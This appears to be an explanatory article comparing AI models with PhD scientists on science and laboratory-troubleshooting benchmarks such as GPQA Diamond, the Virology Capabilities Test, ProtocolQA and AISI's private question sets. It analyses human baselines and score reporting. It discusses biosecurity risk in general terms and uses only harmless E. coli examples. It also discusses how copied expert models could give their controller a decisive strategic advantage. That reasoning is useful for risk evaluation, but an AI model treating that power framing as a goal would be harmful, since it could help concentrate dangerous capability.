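# AI models that outscore scientists on expert knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting tests

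## What is being compared when a model is said to beat an expert?

Since 2024 the strongest AI language models have scored above scientists with doctorates on written tests of graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. Since 2025 they have also scored above virologists on written questions about laboratory work that went wrong. A language model is a program that learns from very large collections of text to produce its own, so the same model can write a letter, computer code or an exam answer. The best-known comparisons use two tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in the three sciences, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions with text and images on practical problems in virology laboratories. The scores attract attention because expertise is scarce and building new technology, including weapons, requires a good deal of it.

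The first claim that a model beat experts on GPQA Diamond appeared in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced a model named o1. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the questions and found that o1 scored higher. The company cautioned that this didn't make o1 better than a PhD scientist at everything, and claimed an advantage only on some of the problems such a scientist should be able to solve. Most of the later disagreement is about how much better performance on some problems shows about a model's overall ability compared with an expert's.

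### Models, tests and human scores

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The frontier changes quickly, so published results soon describe older models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, came out on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, 2025) and covers models from 2022 to October 2025. The systems it calls "today's systems" are now about a year old.

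A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to break hard steps into easier ones and to change approach when the current one failed, and that its scores rose when it had more computing time for each answer. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article for the news site Transformer, Yoshua Bengio and Carina Prunkl, who worked on an international scientific report on AI safety, wrote that developers now train all major general-purpose models this way.

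A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers, which researchers use to compare models. An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. A benchmark score means very little alone. For example, 40% is not much of an achievement on a test with four options per question, where blind guessing gives 25%. But it is a long way above chance on multiple-response questions, which count as right only when the candidate picks every correct statement and no other. With five statements there are 31 ways to tick at least one, so a guesser succeeds about 3% of the time.

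AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and gave them to specialists, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that scored 40% on both would therefore beat the experts in biology but not in chemistry. AISI also reported that the best models exceeded its expert baseline by up to 60%. That is a relative increase, so a model that exceeded the 38% baseline by 60% would score about 61% and still get almost four questions in ten wrong.

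A model's score also depends on test conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed. Human candidates get one attempt at the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. When OpenAI ran o1 on the 2024 exam, the model solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems (74%) with a single attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the average to 12.5 (83%), and using a separate scoring function to rank and choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 13.9 (93%).

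The conditions set for the human experts matter as much. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research taste (roughly, good judgement about which experiments to run), includes both a deliberately weak submission that any serious attempt should beat and an expert baseline. For the expert baseline, *TasteVal* recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same time and computing budgets and the same coding model, but they could not use AI to help design experiments or interpret the results. The baseline is the best human attempt at each task, so a model could beat the average specialist on every task and still fall short of it.

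Readers of company reports often cannot tell which of these choices the testers made. Partly for this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to describe who the human participants were, how the testers recruited them, how they performed, how their test differed from the model's, and what the testers did to get them to perform well. It also points to claims that a model is "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise. The word "expert" can itself cover a wide range of people. AISI's specialists were PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", and its example of an equivalent is someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy, which may not involve laboratory work.

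### Four things that "expert" can mean

Even when the baseline is spelled out, it may not be clear what the test measures. For example, a student might spread a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* on a dish of nutrient jelly, leave it overnight in an incubator at 37 °C, and find in the morning that nothing has grown.

To begin with, an expert might be someone who **knows the facts**, for example that *E. coli* grows best at about human body temperature, that some antibiotics kill any bacterium lacking a particular resistance gene, and that healthy colonies usually show up overnight. These facts are in textbooks, and multiple-choice questions can test whether someone knows them.

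An expert can also **reason from the facts** to a conclusion that is not in the textbook. In good conditions an *E. coli* cell divides about every 20 minutes, so in ten hours it can go through 30 divisions and produce 2³⁰ cells, or roughly a billion, which form a visible colony. If the incubator is too cool and each division takes two hours, the cell goes through only five divisions in ten hours and produces 32 cells, too few to see without a microscope. A dish that looks empty may therefore still hold live bacteria, and the right move may be to warm it up and wait.

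**Diagnosing a failed experiment** is harder because nobody gives the student the relevant numbers. The bacteria may have died in storage. The jelly may contain an antibiotic that this strain cannot survive. The incubator may have been off all night, or the student may have picked up the bacteria with a wire loop still hot from the flame. A good diagnostician has a sense of which causes are likely and knows a quick check to tell them apart. For example, the student can spread the same bacteria on a dish without antibiotic. If colonies appear, the stock is alive and the antibiotic is the likely cause. A troubleshooting question describes a failed experiment like this one and asks for the cause or the remedy. Answering it is easier than diagnosing a real failure in one respect, because the question's writer has already decided which details are worth mentioning, while a student at the bench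 has to notice unprompted that the incubator's light is off.

Finally, an expert can carry out the work by hand. To grow cells on a plate, for example, someone has to let the hot wire loop cool long enough, spread the cells without tearing the jelly, and hold the lid close to keep out mould. A language model can describe these movements but cannot make them, and written tests do not measure the skill they take.

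AISI tests these abilities at least partly separately. It has question sets for knowledge, long tasks in which a model must write a laboratory procedure, and troubleshooting questions. Some of the troubleshooting questions include images and imitate a beginner asking for help, for instance with identifying colonies in a dish or dealing with contamination. AISI also runs studies in which people use models during physical experiments. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models had far surpassed PhD-level knowledge of biology, and immediately adds that "knowledge alone is far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

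These distinctions rarely matter with people. A microbiologist who does well in a written exam has usually also spent years at the bench, so the exam is decent evidence of their other skills. A language model acquired its knowledge differently, so a high score on factual questions is weaker evidence that it can troubleshoot and no evidence of manual skill. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem an "evaluation gap": benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Its clearest example is medicine, where leading models can pass exams, yet in one study it cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked. Exam scores are still some evidence, since a model that failed the exam would probably do badly in the clinic too.

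Four more terms come up whenever researchers try to close this gap.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down or cannot fully put into words. In the example, it includes a feel for how hard one can press on the jelly. Bengio and colleagues describe it as practical expertise that people usually build only through hands-on laboratory experience, though they think models can already supply some kinds of it.

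Wet-lab studies, in which people do physical experiments, are slower and more expensive than question sets, and in biology they also face legal limits. Researchers who want to know whether a model would help with dangerous work therefore often study similar but harmless procedures. Bengio and colleagues give the example of growing low-risk bacteria.

A novice is a study participant with little or no experience of laboratory biology. Novices matter because one worry about AI is that it could let untrained people do what only specialists can do now. People still disagree about whether models mainly do this or mainly make specialists faster.

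Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with a comparison resource, usually the internet alone. Even a very capable model gives no uplift on a task that people can already do with a web search. Researchers often measure uplift with a randomised trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model.

Reports express uplift in more than one way, and the choice changes how large it sounds. If 30 of 100 novices grow colonies with the internet alone and 50 of 100 do so with a model, the gain is 20 percentage points. The same result is also a 2.3-fold increase in the odds of success (successes divided by failures), from 30/70 to 50/50.

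### From right answers to power

The large claims about AI and expertise, hopeful or fearful, rest on a chain with five links:

1. **Right answers.** The model gives the correct response to a question that has one.
2. **Useful advice.** Its response fits this dish, this incubator and this student's own description of the problem, and the student can follow it.
3. **A user who can apply it.** The student understands the advice, believes it, and has the skill and the equipment to act on it.
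4. **A physical result.** Colonies grow.
5. **Power.** The result gives somebody a new ability that matters to other people, whether that is a medicine, an industrial lead or a weapon.

Benchmarks mostly test the first link in this chain and some of the second. As an invented example, suppose the model's answer is right 90% of the time, a right answer becomes usable advice 80% of the time, the student manages to apply such advice half the time, and the dish then produces colonies 70% of the time. The overall chance of success is about 25%. If the model were always right, that would rise only to 28%. Helping the student apply the advice would raise it far more.

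The multiplication understates the chance of success in one way, because people try again. At 25% a time, four independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success, and with *E. coli* an attempt takes only a day and a plastic dish. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a student can tell the model what went wrong. That helps if the model diagnoses failures well, but much less if every attempt fails for the same reason. A second attempt may not be possible where each one takes months or uses up rare materials.

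The last link depends on more than laboratory success, since growing *E. coli* in a dish does not make anyone powerful. The most extreme form of power here is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, whether a technology provides this advantage depends on the holder's situation, so one that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

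Expertise matters here because building a large technological lead takes a great deal of expert work, and experts are slow to train, while a model can be copied quickly. If a model could do the work of a good scientist, whoever controlled it could put thousands of copies on a problem, given enough computing power, while rivals were still training more scientists. The argument depends on every step being true, and also on rivals not having a similar model. AISI, citing outside data, put the performance gap between proprietary and openly available models at four to eight months in late 2025. A lead that short is decisive only if its holder can turn it into a lasting advantage before others catch up.

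## How far have models overtaken PhD scientists on graduate science questions?

The best models in 2026 answer about 96% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, compared with the usual figure of about 70% for PhD scientists. In September 2024, when OpenAI first claimed a lead over the scientists, its model o1 scored 77%. Most of the improvement behind that lead came in physics and chemistry, because Diamond has very few biology questions. A private question set that AISI wrote is better evidence for biology.

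### Building GPQA

David Rein and seven colleagues made GPQA at the end of 2023. The name stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, and "Google-proof" means that a clever person with a search engine should still get the answer wrong. Specialists in physics, chemistry and biology wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. Other specialists in the same subject then tried them, as did skilled outsiders. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses GPQA as a test, describes the outsiders as people with PhDs in other scientific fields who could search the internet freely. They spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, and got 34% right.

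One question in the set, which Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reproduces on its leaderboard page, gives the lifetimes of two quantum states as 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which of four energy gaps would be wide enough to tell them apart. Under the uncertainty principle, a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, with a spread of roughly Planck's constant divided by 2π and by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, the spread is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts, so only the first is larger than the spread. A physicist can solve this in a minute or two, but a biologist with a browser first has to work out which principle applies, because the question doesn't name it.

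GPQA has three nested sets of questions: extended (546), main (448) and Diamond (198). A question got into Diamond only if both specialists who checked it answered correctly and at most one of three non-specialists did. Two specialists who were guessing would both be right only one time in sixteen, so a Diamond question probably has a sound answer. The non-specialists' failures suggest that finding the answer takes training in the subject.

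GPQA was expensive to build, but Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, thinks it was worth the money. Because the experts tried each other's questions, he says, you could tell that "the chemistry questions are really hard for the physicists". He credits that effort with keeping GPQA useful for about a year longer than some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks, which stopped being useful as soon as o1 came out.

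### What the human scores measure

Four human scores are in circulation, and people often attach them to the wrong set of questions.

The specialists who checked GPQA scored 65%. Some of these "PhD experts" had PhDs in the relevant field, and others were still working towards one. Their score rises to 74% if clear slips that they recognised when they looked back are discounted. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* instead describes the discount as one for questions that the experts later judged flawed, which would put the fault with the question writers. Raising the score from 65% to 74% takes 9 to 12 slips in every 100 answers, depending on whether slips are counted as correct or removed from the total. Slips therefore account for a quarter to a third of the specialists' wrong answers.

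The outsiders scored 34%, only nine points better than guessing, after half an hour with full internet access. This is good evidence that the questions were Google-proof for the people who tried them in 2023.

These three figures describe GPQA as a whole. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another leaderboard, and *USA* give 65% and 34% as the expert and outsider scores on Diamond, but the rule used to select Diamond questions makes those scores impossible. If at most one outsider in three got each question right, the outsiders cannot have averaged more than 33.3% on Diamond, and they probably averaged a good deal less. The specialists must have scored close to 100%, since a question was included only if they answered it correctly. A model's 96% on Diamond is therefore not comparable to the experts' 65%, which is their score on all of GPQA.

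Comparing people with models on Diamond requires testing specialists who had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI did this in 2024 with its own recruits, but the text of its announcement doesn't give their score, how many there were or how long they had. The figure people usually repeat is about 70%. insidejob (2026), an anonymous website that collects benchmark results, lists PhD-level experts at 69.7% on Diamond, which would be 138 of the 198 questions. That is weak evidence for such a widely repeated figure, but the figure is plausible and is for the right set of questions.

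New experts got about 70% on questions that earlier experts had answered almost perfectly, partly because the earlier experts had been lucky. Some questions got into Diamond because both checkers guessed well or happened to specialize in the topic. A chemist who makes drugs and one who studies flames both have chemistry PhDs, but each will struggle with some questions in the other's specialty.

### The crossing in September 2024

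OpenAI published results for GPT-4o, its previous main model; o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model; and o1. The table below shows how often each model answered correctly with one attempt per question. OpenAI gave the percentages but not the number of questions in each subject, which can be calculated.

| Subject | Questions (inferred) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
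| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| All of Diamond | 198 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

The number of questions in each subject can be worked out from a second set of scores that OpenAI published, which count only the most common answer from 64 attempts. Under that rule each question is either right or wrong, so a score must be the number of correct answers divided by the total. In biology the three models scored 63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4%, which are 12, 14 and 13 out of 19. No smaller total fits all three scores. The same method gives 93 questions for chemistry and 86 for physics. The three totals add up to 198, the size of Diamond, and weighting the single-attempt scores by them reproduces OpenAI's overall percentages.

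(The overall majority-vote scores fit less well. o1-preview's subject scores add up to 147 right answers, or 74.2%, and OpenAI's table has 78.3%. The single-attempt figures are the safer ones to use.)

The o1 model answered about 53 more of the 198 questions correctly than GPT-4o did. Roughly 29 of those were in physics, 23 in chemistry, and one or two in biology. Physics may have gained most because its answers more often require a calculation.

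If the PhD recruits got 138 questions right, o1's average of 153 put it 15 ahead. But o1 earned 140 of its 153 in physics and chemistry. If it had got every biology question wrong, it would still have scored 70.7%, a point above the PhDs, and the headline result would still have been that a model had beaten human experts in physics, chemistry and biology.

o1 did about as well as GPT-4o in biology. By majority vote, it answered 13 of the 19 questions correctly, one more than GPT-4o and one fewer than o1-preview, its early version. Each question is worth more than five percentage points, so chance could easily account for these differences.

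OpenAI's table gives scores by subject for the models but not for the experts, so it doesn't show whether o1 beat the biologists in biology or the chemists in chemistry. Its 64.7% in chemistry is lower than the recruits' overall 70%. If the chemists among them did about as well as everyone else, o1 was still behind in chemistry and owed its overall lead to physics. The results support the claim that o1 had passed PhD experts on Diamond as a whole, but OpenAI did not publish the evidence needed to show that it had passed them in each science.

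### From 77% to saturation

GPQA scores rose quickly both before and after o1. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Vals AI's scores are easier to compare with one another because it has tested models from several developers in the same way. In its tests, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, got 30.6%, not much better than guessing. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o got 50.3%, and o1 got 73.2%, four points lower than in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's later models o3 and GPT-5 got 84.1% and 85.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, got 91.7%, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, got 95.5%.

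Some of the newest figures come from the developers, who have an interest in reporting high scores. Epoch AI checked such figures for models released up to 2025 by running the test itself on the best model from each of eight developers. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 86.4% and 84.8%, and for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, 87.5% and 87.0%. Epoch found no statistically significant inflation for any of the eight, but its measurements had a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so it could not have detected inflation of two or three points. Seven of the scores were the developers' own, and six of those were higher than Epoch's, by 1.4 points on average. Choosing favourable settings could explain a gap that small, and it doesn't change the comparison with people.

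The table below gives the latest scores and marks OpenAI's figures for its own models as self-reported. They come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name. Each is a model's best result at any effort setting (roughly, how long the model may work on an answer).

| Model | OpenAI's table | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.0%, self-reported | – | 96.3% |
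| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 94.6%, self-reported | 95.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | – | 95.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 95.3% | 94.4% | 95.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 93.7% | 93.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 93.7% | 93.4% | – |

Scores from independent testers and developers now agree to within about a point, and the models' scores are nearly as close to each other. Vals AI runs the 198 questions under two prompts, which makes 396 answers per model. Its top two models differ by one answer, and first and tenth place differ by nine. Artificial Analysis measured a slightly lower score for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting (96.1%) than at the one below it (96.3%). These differences are too small to show which model knows more science.

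Burnham dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after the benchmark appeared, and by May 2026 Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was calling it "clearly saturated". Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models. The nine-test index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* doesn't include GPQA Diamond. Developers now learn more from harder collections such as Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score in OpenAI's table is 65%.

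Models may never reach a perfect score, and it wouldn't matter much if they didn't. A model that scores 96% gets about eight questions wrong, and some of those may be due to errors in the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to look for suspect answers and flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covered.

OpenAI's recruits scored 69.7%, getting 60 questions wrong. By that measure, the best models make about one error for every seven or eight a PhD scientist makes, while covering three sciences. Cheap, fast models now beat the recruits too. Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's leaderboard, some of which are the same model in different settings, 96 score higher than the recruits did. Gemini 3.8 Flash takes about 20 seconds per question, whereas the outsiders in 2023 spent half an hour and mostly got the answer wrong.

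Burnham thinks it is fair to infer from a high Diamond score that a model will do well on other self-contained science questions with short, checkable answers. The inference is narrow, but there are a great many such questions.

### AISI's private questions

GPQA is public and multiple-choice, and it contains almost no biology. AISI's question sets are private, so a model is much less likely to have seen the answers in training. The questions are open-ended, so a model can't do well by eliminating bad options. More than 280 of them are in biology, about 15 times as many as in GPQA Diamond. These cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, reading the output of computational tools and general knowledge of the subject. The questions are hard enough that the specialists scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

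AISI found that a model first beat the biology specialists at the beginning of 2024, months before any developer had released a reasoning model like o1. That early-2024 date is better than September 2024 for when models passed PhD biologists on written questions, because it rests on hundreds of biology questions instead of 19. Models beat the chemistry specialists later. In December 2025 AISI described chemistry as "quickly catching up" with biology, although by then the best models had beaten the specialists in both.

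The later margin of up to 60% in biology is relative to the specialists' score, not a difference in percentage points. AISI reports results relative to this baseline as −0.4 for 2022 and +0.6 for 2025. The specialists scored 38%, so a model 40 percentage points below them would have scored less than zero. Read as proportions, the results mean that models scored about 23% in 2022, passed the specialists in early 2024, and reached about 61% in 2025.

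Relative margins depend heavily on how well the humans did. A model that scored 61% on both of AISI's sets would be 60% ahead of the biologists but only 27% ahead of the chemists, because the chemists scored higher than the biologists. This probably accounts for some of the apparent lag in chemistry. The same problem affects comparisons between AISI's result and Diamond. A model that scores 96% on Diamond is 26 points, or 38%, ahead of OpenAI's recruits. AISI's best model was 60% ahead of the biologists, but its lead in points was slightly smaller, at 23.

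The models' own scores on the two tests are also far apart, though the best models were well ahead of the specialists on both. The most recent models in AISI's report date from October 2025, when the best models scored above 90% on Diamond or were about to. The best model in the report still got about four in ten of AISI's open-ended biology questions wrong.

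## How do models compare with experts on laboratory troubleshooting tests?

The best models now score well above PhD scientists on most written troubleshooting tests, and in virology they have done so since at least April 2025. The main exception is a test in which OpenAI takes published laboratory procedures, plants a mistake in each, and asks test-takers to give the fix in their own words. OpenAI's newest model does about as well on that test as the median PhD scientist.

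### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT came out in April 2025. Most of its developers came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. PhD-level virologists, including some doctoral students, wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, the questions cover the fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge needed in a virology laboratory, and the writers tried to make them impossible to answer with a web search.

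According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each question on the test describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and then lists four to ten statements about it. Everyone's scores are low partly because the multiple-response scoring is strict.

The developers recruited 36 virologists for the expert baseline and tested each on questions from their own sub-areas, to avoid the mismatch of specialties that affected GPQA's chemists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except a language model or a colleague.

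The virologists averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released the same month, scored 43.8%. When the test's developers compared o3 with each virologist on questions from that person's specialty, it outscored 94% of them, which would be 34 people if the comparison included all 36. All but one of the frontier models in the study beat the average virologist.

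These margins are large, but o3 answered only about 141 of the 322 questions correctly. A laboratory that relied on it for such problems would have received a fully correct answer less than half the time, although some of its other answers may have erred on only one statement and still contained useful advice.

Models that outscored the virologists on these questions were probably available to the public well before anyone measured it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post announcing the test, says models passed the virologists "many months before" the evaluation could confirm it. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. According to the abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website, the top score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more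 than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists. If o3 did about as well on the text-only questions as on the whole test, the best model of late 2022 scored 11% or less, at most half the experts' average. Models would then have gone from half the experts' score or less to double it in about two and a half years.

Two other tests use the same multiple-response format. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with human pathogens, including controlling contamination and interpreting results. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers basic laboratory techniques, troubleshooting and calculations. Zhang and colleagues mainly studied novices working with a model's help, but they also report expert scores of 31.0% on the HPCT and 32.5% on the MBCT. Models working alone averaged 41.1% on the HPCT and scored 49.2% on the MBCT.

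A model no longer has to be at the frontier to score about as well as virologists. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an open model from Meta designed for programming. It scored no better than other open models on the VCT and the HPCT, but still roughly matched the human experts.

### Four tests and one leading model in August 2025

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge for the two downloadable models OpenAI released that August and for several others. The model o3 scored highest on all four, but how it compared with human scientists depended on the test.

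One test used 350 private virology questions from SecureBio, and every model scored above the human average of 40%. This test is often confused with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has a different number of questions and a different human score. OpenAI describes this test's questions as multiple-choice but does not say who the humans were, the kind of omission the STREAM reporting standard is meant to prevent. These people scored almost twice as high as the virologists did on the VCT, so the scoring was probably more lenient. A format with one right option per question, for instance, would explain the higher score. Images can't have mattered much to the outcome, since the two new models cannot take images as input and still beat the human average.

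On ProtocolQA, by contrast, experts outscored the models. The test is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks from the research organisation FutureHouse. To write the questions, researchers altered or deleted a step in published protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) and described the result of following the faulty version. In the original test, candidates choose the correction from a list. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that candidates had to supply the correction themselves, then gave them to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and a higher baseline, which OpenAI called the consensus of the experts, was 54%. Every model scored below both, including o3, which had scored twice as high as the virologists a few months earlier.

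OpenAI built a third test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and never published it. It has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. An outsider could answer the tacit-knowledge questions only by contacting a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Only people who have tried the procedure are supposed to know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. A PhD expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and all the models beat that. None reached 80%, which is the score the experts get if their most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer. Pooling answers usually raises the score because experts who know the answer agree on it, while guesses tend to differ.

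For a new test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write out protocols they had used themselves, with exact steps, equipment and materials. Anyone who started from a published protocol had to change several steps substantially. The scientists then wrote three questions per protocol, each describing a realistic mistake in carrying it out and the failure that resulted. After an independent review, 52 protocols and 156 questions remained. Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. No model reached that score, though o3 came closest.

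### Why the results differ

The three tests would present the same failure differently, for example a dish of *E. coli* that is still empty in the morning. A question in the style of the VCT would describe the dish, perhaps with a photograph, and list half a dozen statements for the candidate to judge, such as "the jelly contains an antibiotic that kills this strain". A question in the style of ProtocolQA would print the instructions with the incubator set to 4 °C instead of 37 °C, report the empty dish and ask what to change. For TroubleshootingBench, a microbiologist would write down how they personally spread bacteria and then introduce a slip in technique, such as using a wire loop still hot from the flame.

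Open-ended tests require candidates to come up with the cause of a problem, not just judge given statements. That alone makes these tests harder for a candidate who knows a lot but cannot tell which knowledge applies.

The subject matter probably affects the results too. The VCT's questions come from specialised parts of virology where experts with internet access get fewer than a quarter right, so a model that has read the whole literature has an advantage. ProtocolQA uses common procedures with errors that OpenAI calls "egregious". Most working biologists have used at least some of those procedures, so wide reading gives a model less of an advantage.

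The result can also depend on which human score the model is compared with. The VCT's usual figure is a mean, the SecureBio set has an average, ProtocolQA has a median and a higher figure, and TroubleshootingBench has only an 80th percentile. On the VCT, o3 beat both the mean and the 80th percentile, which OpenAI estimates at 31%. On TroubleshootingBench, using an average might have changed the result, because a model can score below the third- or fourth-best person out of twelve and still beat the average one.

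OpenAI called the 54% human score on ProtocolQA the consensus baseline in 2025 and the 80th percentile in 2026. The later label makes more sense, because 19 people writing free-text answers will rarely agree closely enough for one answer to count as the most common. If that label is right, about four of the 19 scientists scored higher than 54%.

A failed experiment usually has several possible causes, but a test question with a planted error has only one official answer. If no bacteria grow in a dish, a candidate could reasonably answer that they died in storage, but would lose the point if the question writer had planted a fault in the incubator. This ambiguity would lower everyone's scores, including the scientists', and put the realistic maximum well below 100%.

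### AISI's troubleshooting questions

The open-ended format can't explain ProtocolQA's result alone, because AISI's troubleshooting questions are open-ended too and models do far better on them.

These questions are a subset of the private chemistry and biology sets. They simulate problems that commonly come up during experiments, and a group of language models grades the answers. The specialists scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. AISI first saw a model beat them in mid-2024, a few months after models had passed the specialists on the full biology set. By the end of 2025, every frontier model it tested could beat the specialists on troubleshooting.

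The widely quoted claim that models are "up to 90% better" than experts at troubleshooting comes from this test. Like the 60% figure for knowledge questions, the 90% is relative to the specialists' score. AISI gives that score as 44%, so the best model scored about 83%.

AISI's specialists scored 44% on its troubleshooting test, and OpenAI's median scientist scored 42% on ProtocolQA. Both tests ask for free-text answers about failed experiments, yet in the same year the best models scored about 83% on AISI's test and under 42% on ProtocolQA. The questions may explain some of the difference, since AISI's cover problems that laboratory workers commonly run into, while ProtocolQA's require finding one altered step in a long procedure. Grading may also explain some of it. An answer that lists several likely causes could score well if graders give credit for good advice and badly if they accept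 only the planted error. AISI says that checking the quality of its automated graders is a significant focus of its work on methods, but it keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how much the graders reward thoroughness.

The questions with images, which imitate a beginner asking for help, form a separate test of three tasks that AISI does not name. The experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on them, and each model attempted every task 20 times. AISI says that until recently the models' answers were far worse than the advice someone could get from a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. Models first beat the experts in mid-2025, about a year later than on the text questions. Reading images was therefore a weakness for a time, and it disappeared within months of o3's result on the VCT.

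### Scores in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results on the VCT, the open-ended ProtocolQA, the Gryphon test and TroubleshootingBench. Astra scored about 25 points above the 80th-percentile virologist on the VCT and 12 points above the 80th-percentile scientist on TroubleshootingBench. On ProtocolQA it scored 41.4%, almost exactly the median OpenAI had reported for its scientists a year earlier, and well below 54%.

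In the table, Astra's scores from OpenAI's own runs count refused questions as wrong. The HPCT scores come from SecureBio, which tested Astra before release and left refused questions out of the calculation.

| Test | Format | Human baseline | First model above it | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 multiple-response questions, some with images | 22.1% (mean of 36 virologists) | Before April 2025, model not identified | 55.8% (GPT-6 Astra) |
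| SecureBio's private virology set | 350 multiple-choice questions | 40% (average) | By August 2025, all models tested | Above 40% (August 2025) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions | 42% (median of 19 PhD scientists); 54% (80th percentile or consensus) | None above 54% in OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 cards | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge test | 60 multiple-choice questions | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | By August 2025 for 63%; for 80%, depends on how refusals count | 63.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
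| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 PhD experts) | Between August 2025 and September 2026 | 48.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| AISI troubleshooting, text | Open-ended, graded by language models | 44% (biology); 38% (chemistry) | Mid-2024 | About 83% (biology, late 2025) |
| AISI troubleshooting, images | Three tasks with images | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 | Above experts (2025) |
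| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multiple-response | 31.0% | By February 2026, model not identified | 66.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol); 65.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Multiple-response | 32.5% | By February 2026, model not identified | 49.2% (early 2026 report) |

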